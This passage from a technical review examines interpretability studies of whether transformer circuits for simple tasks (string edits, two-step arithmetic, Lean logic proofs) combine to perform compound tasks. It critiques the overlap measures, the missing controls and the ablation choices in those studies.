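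Circuits look better when measured by faithfulness than by exact match. The copy circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.64 on swap, but it could get about that score just by copying, because most of a swap's output is the same as a copy's. Swapping A B C D E gives E B C D A, so a circuit that copied the string unchanged would be right about B, C, D and the marker that ends the output. That is four positions out of six, or 0.67.

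Mondorf and colleagues therefore also calculated faithfulness only at the positions where the correct outputs of the two operations differ. There, the copy circuit scores 0.01 on swap, as it still copies when the instruction is to swap. Nearly all of the 16% of swap examples that it gets exactly right must be cases where copying also gives the right answer, such as a double swap, which restores the original string.

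The same problem affects circuit overlap. If two tasks have mostly the same output, their circuits will probably share the activations that produce the common part. We learn little from this overlap about the part of the computation that distinguishes a swap from a copy. A test of whether a compound task reuses a step has to be based on the tokens that depend on that step.

Scores at differing positions can also reveal abilities that a circuit's name does not suggest. The outputs of copy and repeat first differ where copy stops and repeat starts the string again. At that position, the repeat circuit's faithfulness on copy is 1.00. It stops at the end of the string when the instruction is to copy, even though every example used to train its mask required at least one repetition. The repeat circuit therefore still responds to some differences between instructions rather than repeating every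 string it receives, and this matters when two circuits are combined.

### How much the circuits overlap

Most pairs of circuits have an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift form a cluster with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and IoMs (overlap relative to the smaller circuit) of 0.58 to 0.62. Append and prepend also overlap strongly, with an IoU of 0.46 and an IoM of 0.61.

Chance does not explain the cluster. Two random circuits of the same sizes as reverse and swap would have an IoM of about 0.16. This baseline is too low, however, because circuits tend to use the same parts of the network. The reverse and swap circuits each keep about 40% of the cross-attention outputs in the last decoder layer but almost nothing in the later decoder MLPs. Random circuits with the same number of activations as reverse and swap in each module would have an IoM of about 0.27, less than half the observed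 0.62.

Even so, the circuits in this cluster are poor substitutes for one another. The swap circuit gets 27% on reverse and 7% on shift. The other four combinations in the cluster score 1% or less. Part of the 27% may come from short strings, since swapping and reversing give the same result for two or three symbols. Mondorf and colleagues note that these circuits overlap heavily but perform poorly on each other's tasks.

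The figures for copying show the gap between overlap and function even more clearly. The copy circuit is the smallest, so its IoM with another circuit is the share of it that the other circuit contains. For the five other one-string circuits, those shares and the accuracy on copy are:

| Circuit | Share of the copy circuit it contains | Accuracy on copy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 42% | 90% |
| Echo | 56% | 83% |
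| Swap | 54% | 65% |
| Shift | 55% | 16% |
| Reverse | 57% | 0% |

The repeat circuit contains the smallest share of the copy circuit but copies best, while the reverse circuit contains the largest share and cannot copy at all. (The published IoUs and circuit sizes imply a somewhat higher share for repeat, about 54%, but that is still the lowest of the five shares calculated in the same way.) Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others and ask whether echo, repeat and swap use it. The overlap data give little support to that idea, because the shares are around one half and show no relation to performance. Perhaps the shared half includes the activations that matter for echo and repeat but not for reverse. Ablating only the shared part would test this.

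### Combining two circuits

The paper's case for composition rests on unions. Mondorf and colleagues report five unions of one-string circuits, two in the main text and three in an appendix. Exact match for the unions was:

| Union | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with reverse | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Swap with reverse | 57% | 2% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 33% |
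| Swap with repeat | 89% | 13% | 0% | 56% | 84% | 31% |
| Shift with echo | 94% | 46% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 56% |
| Reverse with echo | 54% | 6% | 0% | 80% | 27% | 15% |

Some unions score much higher on a task than either of their circuits does alone. The repeat circuit gets 6% on echo and the reverse circuit gets 0%, but their union gets 78%. The union of swap and reverse gets 33% on shift, compared with 7% and 0% separately. The union of swap and repeat gets 56% on reverse, about twice the better of their separate scores. The appendix also reports 31% on swap for the union of reverse and echo, although its chart shows 27%.

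A union can also perform worse than one of its circuits does alone. The repeat circuit scores 90% on copy, but adding the reverse circuit lowers this to 80%. The reverse circuit scores 96% on its own task, but its union with swap scores 45% and its union with repeat scores 10%. The union of swap and repeat fails completely on repeat, where the repeat circuit alone scores 86%. Each union contains its circuits in full, so keeping a circuit's components is evidently not enough to preserve its function. *CircuitTree* likewise reports that plain unions damage circuits in a speech model.

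The 78% on echo cannot be explained as repeat and reverse composing into echo, because neither order produces the right string. Repeating A B C gives A B C A B C, and reversing that gives C B A C B A. Reversing first and then repeating gives the same result, but echo requires A B C C. Swap and reverse do not compose into shift either. Applied to A B C D in either order, they give A C B D, while shift requires B C D A.

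The researchers gave the union the single instruction "echo", an operation the full model had already learned, rather than asking it to repeat and then reverse. With about 70% of the model's activations ablated, enough of its existing ability to echo survives to reach 78%. This result concerns where that ability is in the network and how much redundancy there is, and has no direct bearing on how the network computes g(f(x)).

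The repeat circuit was also already close to performing echo. Given A B C, both operations first output A B C and differ in what follows. The repeat circuit's faithfulness on echo averaged 0.83 overall and 0.64 at the positions where the two outputs differ. Exact match counts an output with one wrong token as a complete failure, so a modest shift in probabilities at one or two positions could raise accuracy from 6% to 78%. Much of the jump could therefore come from correcting outputs that were already nearly right, rather than from a new ability.

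### Replacement values and missing controls

Mondorf and colleagues took a union's replacement values from the first circuit's task, so repeat with reverse could behave differently from reverse with repeat. However, they report each of the five pairs in only one order. The order would not matter if the replacement values were zeros, but they report no such unions.

The asymmetry helps to explain the losses. The first circuit in each union still has the replacement values its mask was trained with. The only change is that some extra activations, which belong to the second circuit, now vary with the input instead of being fixed at their averages. The second circuit also gets extra varying activations, but everything outside the union is now fixed at values from a different task. If the replacement values matter, the second circuit should lose more on its own task. It does so in all five unions:

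| Union | Loss for the first circuit | Loss for the second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with reverse | 17 points | 86 points |
| Swap with reverse | 34 points | 51 points |
| Swap with repeat | 10 points | 86 points |
| Shift with echo | 39 points | 47 points |
| Reverse with echo | 16 points | 87 points |

There are only five unions, and some operations are more fragile than others. But reverse loses only 16 points when it comes first, with echo, and 86 when it comes second, with repeat. The choice of replacement values therefore probably causes a large part of the damage. The smaller losses of the first circuits must come from the extra activations, so the circuits also interfere with each other.

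The gain on echo is easier to trace because the repeat circuit alone and the union of repeat with reverse have the same replacement values. The only difference is that the union also lets the activations in the reverse circuit that aren't in the repeat circuit vary with the input. Based on the published sizes and overlaps, these are roughly 8% to 10% of the model's activations. Adding them raises accuracy on echo from 6% to 78%.

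Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the reverse circuit may shift the repeat circuit's activations into a region that corresponds to another task the model can do, in this case echo. This is plausible and would explain the simultaneous loss of accuracy on repeat, but they did not test it. One could do so by comparing the union's internal activations on echo examples with those of the full model.

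A simpler explanation, compatible with the paper's, is that the union of the repeat and reverse circuits may contain most of the echo circuit. About 50% of the echo circuit lies in the repeat circuit and 46% in the reverse circuit, so the union could contain from about 50% to 96% of it, depending on how much these two portions overlap. The paper does not report this share, but it can be calculated from the ten masks. A share of 90% would make the union's success on echo unsurprising, while 55% would suggest that the model has more than one way to echo.

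The most important missing control is a random one. The full model can do all six operations almost perfectly, so adding activations to the repeat circuit must eventually bring accuracy on echo close to 100%, whatever the order in which they are added. A fair test of whether the reverse circuit's activations help more than others would add random sets with the same number of activations in each module, and also the activations of circuits with less in common with echo. The paper includes neither. The losses in the table show that extra activations can lower accuracy, so a random set might well fail, but the published results don't show whether it would.

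Six circuits give 15 possible pairs, or 30 if the order counts, but the paper reports only five and doesn't explain how the five were chosen. The unreported pairs may include many with no gain on any operation. The paper refers to "set operations" but reports results only for unions. It does not run the intersection of two circuits, which would test whether their shared part can do anything by itself, or the difference, which would show what each circuit needs beyond the shared part.

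Replacement values affect even the claim that neither circuit can echo. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a full set of masks with zeros in place of averages. The resulting repeat circuit alone gets 55% on echo and 1% on copy, compared with 6% and 90% for the circuit trained with averages. The zero-based circuit performs poorly even on repeat, at 23%, and its activations are largely different from those in the average-based circuit. Still, whether the repeat circuit can echo or copy seems to depend on how one ablates the rest of the network.

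The circuits themselves change just as much with the ablation method. For reverse, the masks trained with average-value ablation and zero ablation have an IoU of only 0.21, while the masks for reverse and swap have an IoU of 0.42 under average-value ablation. Circuits for different operations can therefore overlap twice as much as two circuits for the same operation. The masks are stable across random seeds only when the ablation method is fixed.

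### The test the data would allow

PCFG SET would allow a much more direct test of composition, since the model's training data is full of nested expressions. Echo and reverse are a suitable pair because their order matters. "echo reverse A B C" means reversing the string and then echoing it, which gives C B A A, while "reverse echo A B C" gives C C B A. One could run the union of the echo and reverse circuits on both expressions and compare it with random sets of components of the same size. If the union got both right, the two circuits would contain everything needed to apply the operations in the order given. If it did well on each operation alone but failed on the nested expressions, that would be a reason to look for bridge components.

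One could also learn a mask for each nested expression and measure how much of it lies in the union of the single-operation masks. Those masks might already include some components that handle nesting, because their training examples sometimes apply an operation to its own result. A careful experiment would therefore learn them from examples that apply an operation only once.

Mondorf and colleagues scored the unions only on the separate one-string operations, and they did not extract a circuit for any task that combines two different operations.

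## Two-step arithmetic: comparing the union with the compound circuit

Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit for a task that combines two operations and compared it with the union of the circuits for the separate operations, which the string-edit study had not done. Their paper is mainly about fine-tuning (training a pretrained model further on a particular task) and has one short section on composition. They concluded that the union represents the compound circuit effectively. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because the two single-operation circuits already have a lot in common and the researchers did not run the union on the compound task.

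### Three circuits

The compound task is an addition or subtraction in brackets followed by a multiplication or division. For (61 − 45) × 45, the model has to answer 720 without first writing down the intermediate result, 16. One primitive dataset contains additions and subtractions, and the other contains multiplications and divisions, so each "primitive" circuit covers two operations. Extracting a circuit from mixed data can merge distinct mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines this problem with equal mixtures of two tasks.

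Wang and colleagues scored every connection with EAP-IG, a gradient-based attribution method, and kept the top 5%. Keeping 1–2% was enough in earlier studies, but those used simpler tasks and smaller models.

The paper describes the union circuit as a merger of the subtask circuits. A connection can have two scores, one from each subtask, and the paper does not explain how it combined them. Adding the scores would favour connections that both subtasks need, while taking the larger would favour whichever subtask has larger scores overall. The choice affects how connections are ranked, and the comparison with the compound circuit depends on that ranking.

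### Which model, and at what stage of training

The section on composition does not name a model, but the fine-tuning figures in it identify one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The adapter's rank, r, is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A. A higher rank gives the adapter more parameters to train. In the two-step experiment, rank-32 adapters make up 1.7479% of all parameters. This is consistent with the model being Pythia-1.4B, the small open language model used in most of the paper's other experiments. Rank-32 adapters on the four weight matrices in each of its 24 layers have 25,165,824 parameters, which is 1.7479% of the model's total with the adapters included.

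Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the overlap figures come from the pretrained model or from fine-tuned ones, and both possibilities cause problems. The pretrained model got only 0.90% of the two-step problems right, so its compound circuit would mostly be a circuit for producing wrong answers. High faithfulness wouldn't rule this out, because a circuit is faithful if it matches the model, even when the model is wrong. If the models were fine-tuned, there were probably three of them, because each task has its own fine-tuning run in the rest of the paper. The union would then combine circuits from two models and be compared with a circuit from a third.

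Before fine-tuning, the same model got 46.9% of additions and subtractions within 100 right and 39.75% of multiplications and divisions. If it had chained the two steps with independent errors, it would have solved about 19% of the two-step problems, but it solved only 0.90%. The compound problems may involve harder multiplications, which would account for part of the gap. Even so, the pretrained model seems to have had some ability at each step and almost none at using the result of one in the other. Older models of this kind are generally weak at such problems; *All for One* (2025) left the much larger Pythia-6.9B out of its three-number experiments because the model did so poorly on them.

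### Counting the shared connections

To compare two circuits, Wang and colleagues took the k highest-scoring connections of each and counted how many appeared in both lists:

$$\text{Overlap}_k(C_1, C_2) = |\text{Top}_k(C_1) \cap \text{Top}_k(C_2)|$$

Both lists have the same length, so the union has no size advantage over a single circuit. The controls were the overlap between the two single-operation circuits and the overlap between the add/subtract circuit and a circuit for continuing number sequences.

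| Connections in each list | Union and compound | Add/subtract and multiply/divide | Add/subtract and sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 51 | 42 |
| 500 | 259 | 187 | 156 |
| 1,000 | 470 | 357 | 286 |

Almost none of this overlap is due to chance. Pythia-1.4B has about 231,000 connections between its heads and MLPs, so two random lists of 1,000 connections would share about four.

The single-operation comparison accounts for much more of the overlap. Two circuits for different operations, neither of which feeds into the other, share 51 of their top 100 connections, or 74% of the 69 shared by the union and the compound circuit. The figure is 72% for the top 500 and 76% for the top 1,000. The union and the compound circuit share 18 more connections than the single-operation pair in the top 100, 72 more in the top 500 and 113 more in the top 1,000.

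Even this advantage may not be due to composition, because a list merged from two tasks probably identifies the connections used for arithmetic in general better than a list from one task does. Suppose that 100 connections serve arithmetic in general, and that a random 71 of them appear in each task's top 100. Two tasks would then share about 50 connections. If the merged list had 90 of the general connections at the top, it would share about 64 with any third arithmetic task, whether or not that task was built from the first two. These numbers are invented, but the resulting overlaps are close to the observed 51 and 69 without assuming any composition.

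Wang and colleagues could settle this by merging their circuits for sequences and least common multiples and comparing this mismatched union with the compound circuit. An overlap of 65 would leave almost nothing for composition to explain, while an overlap of 45 would make the 69 impressive. They also do not report how much the compound circuit shares with the add/subtract or multiply/divide circuit alone, so the match could come almost entirely from one of the two steps.

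Even on the most favourable reading, 31 of the compound circuit's top 100 connections are missing from the union's top 100, and 530 of its top 1,000 are missing from the union's top 1,000. These aren't necessarily bridge components, because a circuit with 5% of Pythia's connections has about 11,600 of them, so a connection ranked below the union's top 1,000 can still be in the union. The overlap between the whole circuits would give the bridge fraction directly, but the published counts stop at the top 1,000.

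### The subtraction that the method may not see

Attribution finds only the components that matter for the difference between the clean and the corrupted input. In both compound examples that Wang and colleagues print, the corrupted version changes only the last number. For instance, (43 − 7) × 21 becomes (43 − 7) × 88, so the subtraction and its result, 36, stay the same.

Pythia processes text from left to right, so all its activations before the last number are identical in the two runs, and EAP-IG gives a score of zero where nothing changes. If the model computes 43 − 7 before it reaches the last number, that computation adds nothing to the scores of the connections involved. If it computes the 36 later, it may add something, but only to the extent that the last number affects those connections. A faithfulness test would not reveal the omission, because the corrupted run would supply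 the correct 36 from outside the circuit.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues call compound may therefore be mainly a circuit for the second step, which would be a serious problem for a claim about how two steps combine.

The single-operation circuits were found using a different kind of corrupted input, which keeps the numbers and swaps the operator, turning 12 + 7 into 12 − 7. Connections that carry information about the operator therefore tend to score higher. This mismatch could just as easily have lowered the overlap between the union and the compound circuit as raised it. A cleaner design would use the same kind of corruption for every circuit and, for the compound task, change each number and each operator in turn.

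### Choosing layers for larger adapters

The second test used the circuits to guide fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues had developed a variant of LoRA that gives larger adapters to the layers whose connections change most during fine-tuning. It compares the circuits from before and after fine-tuning, adds up the changes in each layer, and gives the five layers with the highest totals adapters of rank 32. The other 19 layers get rank 8. For the two-step task, they selected the five layers once with the compound circuit and once with the union, and fine-tuned the model each time.

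| How the adapters were sized | Adapters' share of parameters | Accuracy on two-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0.9% |
| Rank 8 everywhere | 0.44% | 60.5% |
| Rank 16 everywhere | 0.88% | 61.1% |
| Rank 32 everywhere | 1.75% | 64.7% |
| Five random layers enlarged | 0.72% | 62.3% |
| Five layers chosen with the union | 0.72% | 65.5% |
| Five layers chosen with the compound circuit | 0.72% | 67.2% |

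The union's layers scored 3.2 points higher than random ones and 1.7 points lower than the compound circuit's, so the union recovered about two thirds of the compound circuit's advantage over random layers. It also did slightly better than rank 32 everywhere, with less than half as many trainable parameters. The union is useful in practice because someone who already has the circuits for the steps could skip a preliminary round of fine-tuning on the compound task. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs for each method in their main experiments but don't report the spread, so a gap of 0.8 or 1.7 points is hard to judge.

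The test provides only very coarse evidence about circuits. There are 42,504 ways to choose five layers out of 24, and vastly more ways to choose 11,600 connections out of 231,000. Two circuits could lead to the same choice of five layers without sharing a single connection. It may also be easy to choose good layers for arithmetic. Wang and colleagues found that, in the tasks they examined, the changed connections were concentrated in the middle layers and the early layers hardly changed. Five layers chosen with the circuit for number sequences, or five from the middle of the network, would have been a harder control than five random ones.

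Another limitation is that the adapters change the weights, so the 65.5% shows where extra capacity is useful, not what the original model computes. The fine-tuned model can also use any component in any layer.

Running the union alone on the two-step task would avoid both problems. Wang and colleagues ran individual circuits alone to measure their faithfulness, but they don't report doing this for the union. The test would need a model that can do the task, with all three circuits extracted from that model, because the pretrained Pythia gets almost everything wrong even when intact.

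### Running one arithmetic circuit on another task

The closest work to this test is more recent and uses a different pair of tasks. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) extracted EAP-IG circuits for ten tasks in five language models and ran each circuit alone on the other nine tasks. One task was three-number arithmetic, such as 2 × 1 + 3. Another was to name the part of an expression that has to be calculated first, such as 2 × 5 in 6 + 2 × 5. A person would have to do the second task to do the first. Most of the models were good at both. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 96.0% on the arithmetic and 99.8% on finding the first step.

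Neither circuit could fully do the other's task. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may not find the first step separately when doing arithmetic, and may instead combine several numbers at once or rely on rules of thumb. But each circuit could also fail at the other's task simply because the two tasks require different kinds of output. The circuit for finding the first step has to output part of the expression, while the arithmetic circuit has to output a number that usually isn't in it.

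Kisako and colleagues also found that circuits can look more versatile than they are. In Llama, the circuit for spelling out an expression in words, which requires no calculation, did reasonably well on arithmetic when it included a fixed 2.5% of connections. They think the fixed size let in connections that spelling didn't need, since the spelling circuits in another model transferred less when they were only as large as the task required. A union of two circuits with a fixed 5% each could also benefit from unneeded connections, so its success on two-step problems would mean little without controls of equal size.

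Evidence from individual attention heads is more encouraging for reuse. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the heads of Qwen2.5-14B on expressions with two operations. One head mattered in every type of expression with an addition or subtraction, but had no effect or a slightly negative one when there were only multiplications and divisions. Another head, in an earlier layer, mattered mainly when the expression contained a multiplication. We would expect this pattern if the model used components specific to each operation in a compound expression. But Li and colleagues compared compound expressions only with one another, so we don't know whether these heads play the same role in expressions with only one operation.

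### Circuit stability

A different way to connect circuits with composition is to ask whether a model that uses similar circuits for related problems also generalises better. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a measure for this. Sun does not divide connections into those inside and those outside a circuit. Instead, a soft circuit gives every connection e a number, the average increase in the loss when that connection is ablated:

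$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

M is the full model, M with the subscript {e} is the model without the connection, x is an input and y is the correct output. A soft circuit needs no size cutoff. Sun estimated the numbers with EAP-IG.

The next step is to divide a task into subtasks, for instance by the length of the numbers, and compute a soft circuit for each. Sun compared soft circuits with Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings. If two subtasks put all the connections in the same order of importance, ρ is 1, even if the sizes of the effects differ; if the orders are unrelated, ρ is about 0. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average ρ between two randomly drawn subtasks exceeds a chosen threshold ε. With several ways S of dividing the task, the least stable one counts:

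$$\inf_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

Sun calls two particular subtasks α-equivalent if their ρ is at least α.

In the arithmetic experiment, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers with one to eight digits each, which makes 64 subtasks. At α = 0.4 the subtasks all formed a single cluster, so every kind of addition relied on some of the same components. At α = 0.6 they split into about five clusters, including one for numbers of equal length, one for a longer first number and one for a longer second number.

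Gemma's circuits for adding a 7-digit number to a 2-digit number changed when the order was reversed, although a model that had learned that order doesn't affect a sum could treat the two cases alike. Gemma was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Its accuracy also fell steeply between neighbouring subtasks in different clusters, such as from adding two 6-digit numbers to adding a 6-digit number and a 7-digit number.

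Sun expected errors to accumulate predictably within a cluster, because the model would be reusing the same small additions. Accuracy did decline smoothly in the two clusters that Sun modelled, and an exponential curve fitted it with R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit:

$$y = b - c\,(0.95)^{ax}$$

Here x is the number of digits, and 0.95 is meant to be the model's accuracy on single-digit sums. But a is a free parameter, and 0.95 raised to a suitable power can equal any positive number, so the curve would fit equally well if the true accuracy were different. Because b and c are also free and each curve has at most eight points, almost any smooth decline would fit well. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the model builds long additions from short ones.

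### When different circuits are the right answer

For the second experiment, Sun used Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Boolean expressions, which combine "True" and "False" with "not", "and" and "or". Brackets never change the answer when an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, as in "not not True". A model that had learned this should use the same circuit with and without brackets. Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits, and adding brackets lowered its accuracy by 40%.

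Brackets can change the value of an expression that contains "and". For example, "(not False) and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits for expressions with and without brackets, but this time its accuracy was similar for both. Both results held when Sun added "or".

A difference between circuits therefore accompanied failure in one case and success in the others. Sun accepts this and argues that stability is desirable only where the task calls for it. But predicting performance from the measure also requires knowing which differences between inputs should matter. For a compound task, that means knowing the right way to divide it into steps.

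### Predicting success and predicting components

Sun's subtasks are portions of a dataset, like the easy and hard problems in the early weight-mask experiments, and none supplies an input to another. Similar soft circuits for seven-digit and eight-digit sums suggest that the model treats the two alike, but they don't identify which components compute an intermediate result or which ones use it. Sun also didn't run a union of subtask circuits, or transplant or remove one to see whether accuracy on another subtask changed. The evidence is a correlation between circuit similarity and performance, and problem difficulty could affect both.

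Wang and colleagues asked which components a model uses for a compound task, given the circuits for its steps. Sun asked whether a model will succeed, given how similar its circuits are. One can answer either question without the other. A model could use exactly the expected components for (61 − 45) × 45 and still get it wrong because it multiplies poorly. Another model could always get it right using a separate circuit unrelated to the steps.

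*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) later found this kind of gap in individual problems by comparing arithmetic in digits with the same problems in verbal form. Models that did not engage their digit circuit on a verbal problem almost always got it wrong, but engaging it did not guarantee a right answer. The corresponding prediction for a compound task is that a model fails when it does not engage the circuits for the steps. This would be worth testing, but it would not show what else the model needs to succeed.

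## Short logic proofs: components that only the compound task needs

Sheng and Fu ran the union of the step circuits on a compound task, which neither Mondorf's group nor Wang's did. They used transformers trained to write short logic proofs, and they also removed the bridge components to see which tasks the models then did worse on. Their results suggest that compound proofs depend heavily on components that the steps also need, and that some models need extra components for some of the proofs. It is less clear how much the union can do by itself, because they do not define the measure they used for that test.

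### From an AND proof to an AND-OR proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. At each point in a Lean proof there is a goal and a list of hypotheses, and a command called a tactic works towards the goal. Sheng and Fu gave their models the state of a proof and asked for the tactic that finishes it. Here is a state from AND, one of the primitive tasks, which they call atomic:

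```
p, q, d : Prop
h_p : p,  h_q : q,  h_d : d
⊢ p ∧ q
```

The first line names three propositions, the second gives a proof of each, and the last is the goal, "p and q". The proposition d is a distractor. The target tactic is:

```
exact And.intro h_p h_q
```

In Lean, "exact" is followed by a complete proof of the goal. As *Notes on Lean* explains, And.intro makes a proof of "a and b" from a proof of a and a proof of b. Or.inl makes a proof of "a or b" from a proof of a, and Or.inr makes one from a proof of b.

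In the compound task AND-OR, the hypotheses can be the same, but the goal is (p ∧ q) ∨ r. There is no proof of r, so the model has to prove the left side:

```
exact Or.inl (And.intro h_p h_q)
```

Here f builds the proof of p ∧ q and g turns it into a proof of the whole goal. The benchmark has four atomic and five compound tasks:

| Task | Goal | Atomic circuits in the union |
|---|---|---|
| AND | p ∧ q | – |
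| OR-L | p ∨ q, from a proof of p | – |
| OR-R | p ∨ q, from a proof of q | – |
| ID | p | – |
| AND-OR | (p ∧ q) ∨ r | AND, OR-L |
| OR-AND | (p ∨ q) ∧ r | AND, OR-L |
| AND-OR-AND | (p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ s) | AND, OR-L |
| NESTED-AND | (p ∧ q) ∧ r | AND, ID |
| NESTED-OR | (p ∨ q) ∨ r | OR-L, ID |

The data generator randomises the names, the order of the hypotheses and the distractors, so a model can't memorise whole answers. It could still learn a template for each of the nine patterns.

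The model has to write g before f. By the time it writes Or.inl, it must have selected the left side of the goal, and what remains is close to an ordinary AND proof. Each token also gets a new forward pass, so the task does not require computing all of f and g in one pass. Lean's documentation shows proofs that use a separate command for each step. The user applies Or.inl, Lean displays the new goal, and the user then applies And.intro. Sheng and Fu's models have to write everything in one command and are never given p ∧ q as a separate goal.

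### The models and their training

The main models are all eight-layer transformers with about 416 million parameters and 128 small attention heads per layer. They are either dense or have 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights set to zero. The sparsity technique comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited each neuron to a few connections so that people could follow the circuits. Their sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable. Sheng and Fu saw no steady decline in capability as sparsity increased. On their narrowest dataset, the 90%-sparse models got 74% of proofs right after supervised training, compared with 59% for the dense models.

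Supervised training, in which the model learns from correct tactics, had three versions. The curriculum version used only atomic tasks for the first 30% of training, gradually mixed in compound tasks until the 60% mark, and used all nine tasks after that. Of the other two versions, one used only atomic tasks and the other used only compound tasks.

All three then went through the same reinforcement learning with GRPO, on compound proofs alone. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and GRPO made those with above-average rewards more likely. Sheng and Fu repeated the experiment on two wider datasets, "moderately" and "extensively" expanded. The three starting points and two datasets give six conditions, each with 15 models (three random seeds at each of five sparsity levels).

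### Extracting the core circuit

Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit and calculated the bridge fraction for the most compact kind, which they call the core circuit. The bridge fraction is the share of a compound circuit that lies outside the union of its atomic circuits. The components of a core circuit are individual output channels of the attention layers and MLP neurons. Each model has eight layers with 2,048 channels and 8,192 neurons per layer, or 81,920 components in total.

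To find the circuit, they trained a mask on 100 examples of the task, with a penalty on the number of components kept. The mask used hard-concrete gates, which are random during training but can be exactly zero or one. After training, components with a score above 0.5 stayed in the circuit. The training target was the correct tactic, whereas Mondorf and colleagues had trained their masks to match the full model's output. The choice of target makes little difference for a model that is nearly always right, but it matters here because some of these models rarely chose the correct tactic.

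Sheng and Fu saved whichever mask from training had the best exact match and used the penalised loss only to break ties. This rule favours accuracy over compactness, and the compound circuits kept 51% to 78% of all components on average, compared with 13% to 39% for the string-edit circuits.

### Larger gains came with larger bridges

The averages for the six conditions were:

| Dataset | Supervised training | Compound accuracy before RL | After RL | Share of components in the compound circuit | Bridge fraction |
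|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Curriculum | 43.8% | 68.5% | 51% | 0.343 |
| Moderate | Atomic only | 0.0% | 4.3% | 77% | 0.054 |
| Moderate | Compound only | 36.4% | 50.6% | 72% | 0.021 |
| Extensive | Curriculum | 46.7% | 78.0% | 67% | 0.161 |
| Extensive | Atomic only | 0.0% | 5.6% | 78% | 0.023 |
| Extensive | Compound only | 39.7% | 57.8% | 71% | 0.028 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) added 24.64 and 31.27 points to the compound accuracy of the two curriculum models, which also had the largest bridge fractions. In the other four conditions, RL added between 4 and 18 points, and the bridge fraction was at most 0.054. The models whose circuits were closest to a pure union of the step circuits therefore composed less well. If composing only meant running the step circuits together, we would expect the opposite.

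Sheng and Fu treat this as a directional pattern because it rests on only two curriculum conditions. Between those two, the order is reversed, since the models trained on the extensive dataset gained more and ended with higher accuracy but had less than half the bridge fraction. The compound-only models also complicate the pattern, because they got more than half of the compound proofs right with almost no bridge. A correlation across the 15 models within each condition would be more informative than six averages, but the paper does not give one.

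Another problem with the low bridge fractions is that, in all four low-bridge conditions, one of the two circuits compared is probably for a task the model fails. The atomic-only models solved only about 5% of the compound proofs. The compound-only models seem to have failed the atomic proofs. After reinforcement learning, their accuracy over the whole test suite was 29.7% on the moderate dataset and 33.4% on the extensive one, well below their accuracy on the compound proofs. If all nine tasks count equally, this implies that they got only about 4% and 3% of the atomic proofs right.

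The bridge fraction also depends on the size of the union. In the low-bridge conditions, the part of the compound circuit inside the union makes up roughly 69% to 76% of the whole model, so the union must be at least that large. Almost any circuit would have a small bridge fraction relative to a union of that size. In the curriculum conditions, the corresponding minimum union sizes are about 34% and 57% of the model.

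The atomic-only models may have failed more because of GRPO than because of any difficulty with composition. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. A model that starts at 0% will usually get all eight answers wrong, which leaves it nothing to learn from unless the reward gives partial credit. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a much better result from a similar sequence, with supervised training on separate skills followed by reinforcement learning on their combination. These models outperformed models trained on the combined task from the start, and they adapted with less than a tenth of the combined data. That experiment reserved about 90,000 combined examples for the reinforcement stage, while Sheng and Fu used 500 per task.

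### Removing the bridge

Ablation gives stronger evidence than the comparison between training conditions. In four models, dense and 75%-sparse, each with and without reinforcement learning, Sheng and Fu replaced every bridge component's activation with its average value. They did not ablate any other components. They measured exact match on 200 examples per task, with the model predicting each token of the tactic from the correct tokens before it.

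This is how accuracy on each compound task changed when they removed its bridge:

| Task | 75%-sparse, after RL | Dense, after RL | 75%-sparse, supervised only | Dense, supervised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-OR | 100% → 93% | 53.5% → 53.5% | 85.5% → 85.5% | 53.5% → 53.5% |
| OR-AND | 99.5% → 94% | 99% → 77% | 99.5% → 98.5% | 100% → 62% |
| AND-OR-AND | 99% → 46% | 53.5% → 4.5% | 85% → 84.5% | 53.5% → 36% |
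| NESTED-AND | 99.5% → 40.5% | 99.5% → 99% | 99.5% → 0% | 99.5% → 0% |
| NESTED-OR | 97.5% → 29.5% | 30% → 30% | 70% → 70% | 30.5% → 30% |

In the sparse model with reinforcement learning, performance dropped on all five compound tasks, while accuracy on the corresponding atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or above. We would expect this from a union of subtask circuits plus a bridge. However, the drop was small for AND-OR and OR-AND and severe for the other three.

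The other models are much less consistent. In nine of their 15 task results, removing the bridge lowered performance by at most one percentage point. In the other six, it lowered performance by between 17.5 and 99.5 points, and both supervised models failed completely on NESTED-AND. So a supervised model can depend on bridge components before any reinforcement learning. The supervised and reinforced models came from different datasets, so the table does not show how reinforcement learning changed a given model.

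The fall in compound accuracy after removing the bridge is more informative than the atomic results. An atomic circuit is a set of components that still works when everything else is ablated, and the bridge is only part of the rest. If the extraction worked, removing the bridge should therefore leave the atomic tasks intact almost by definition.

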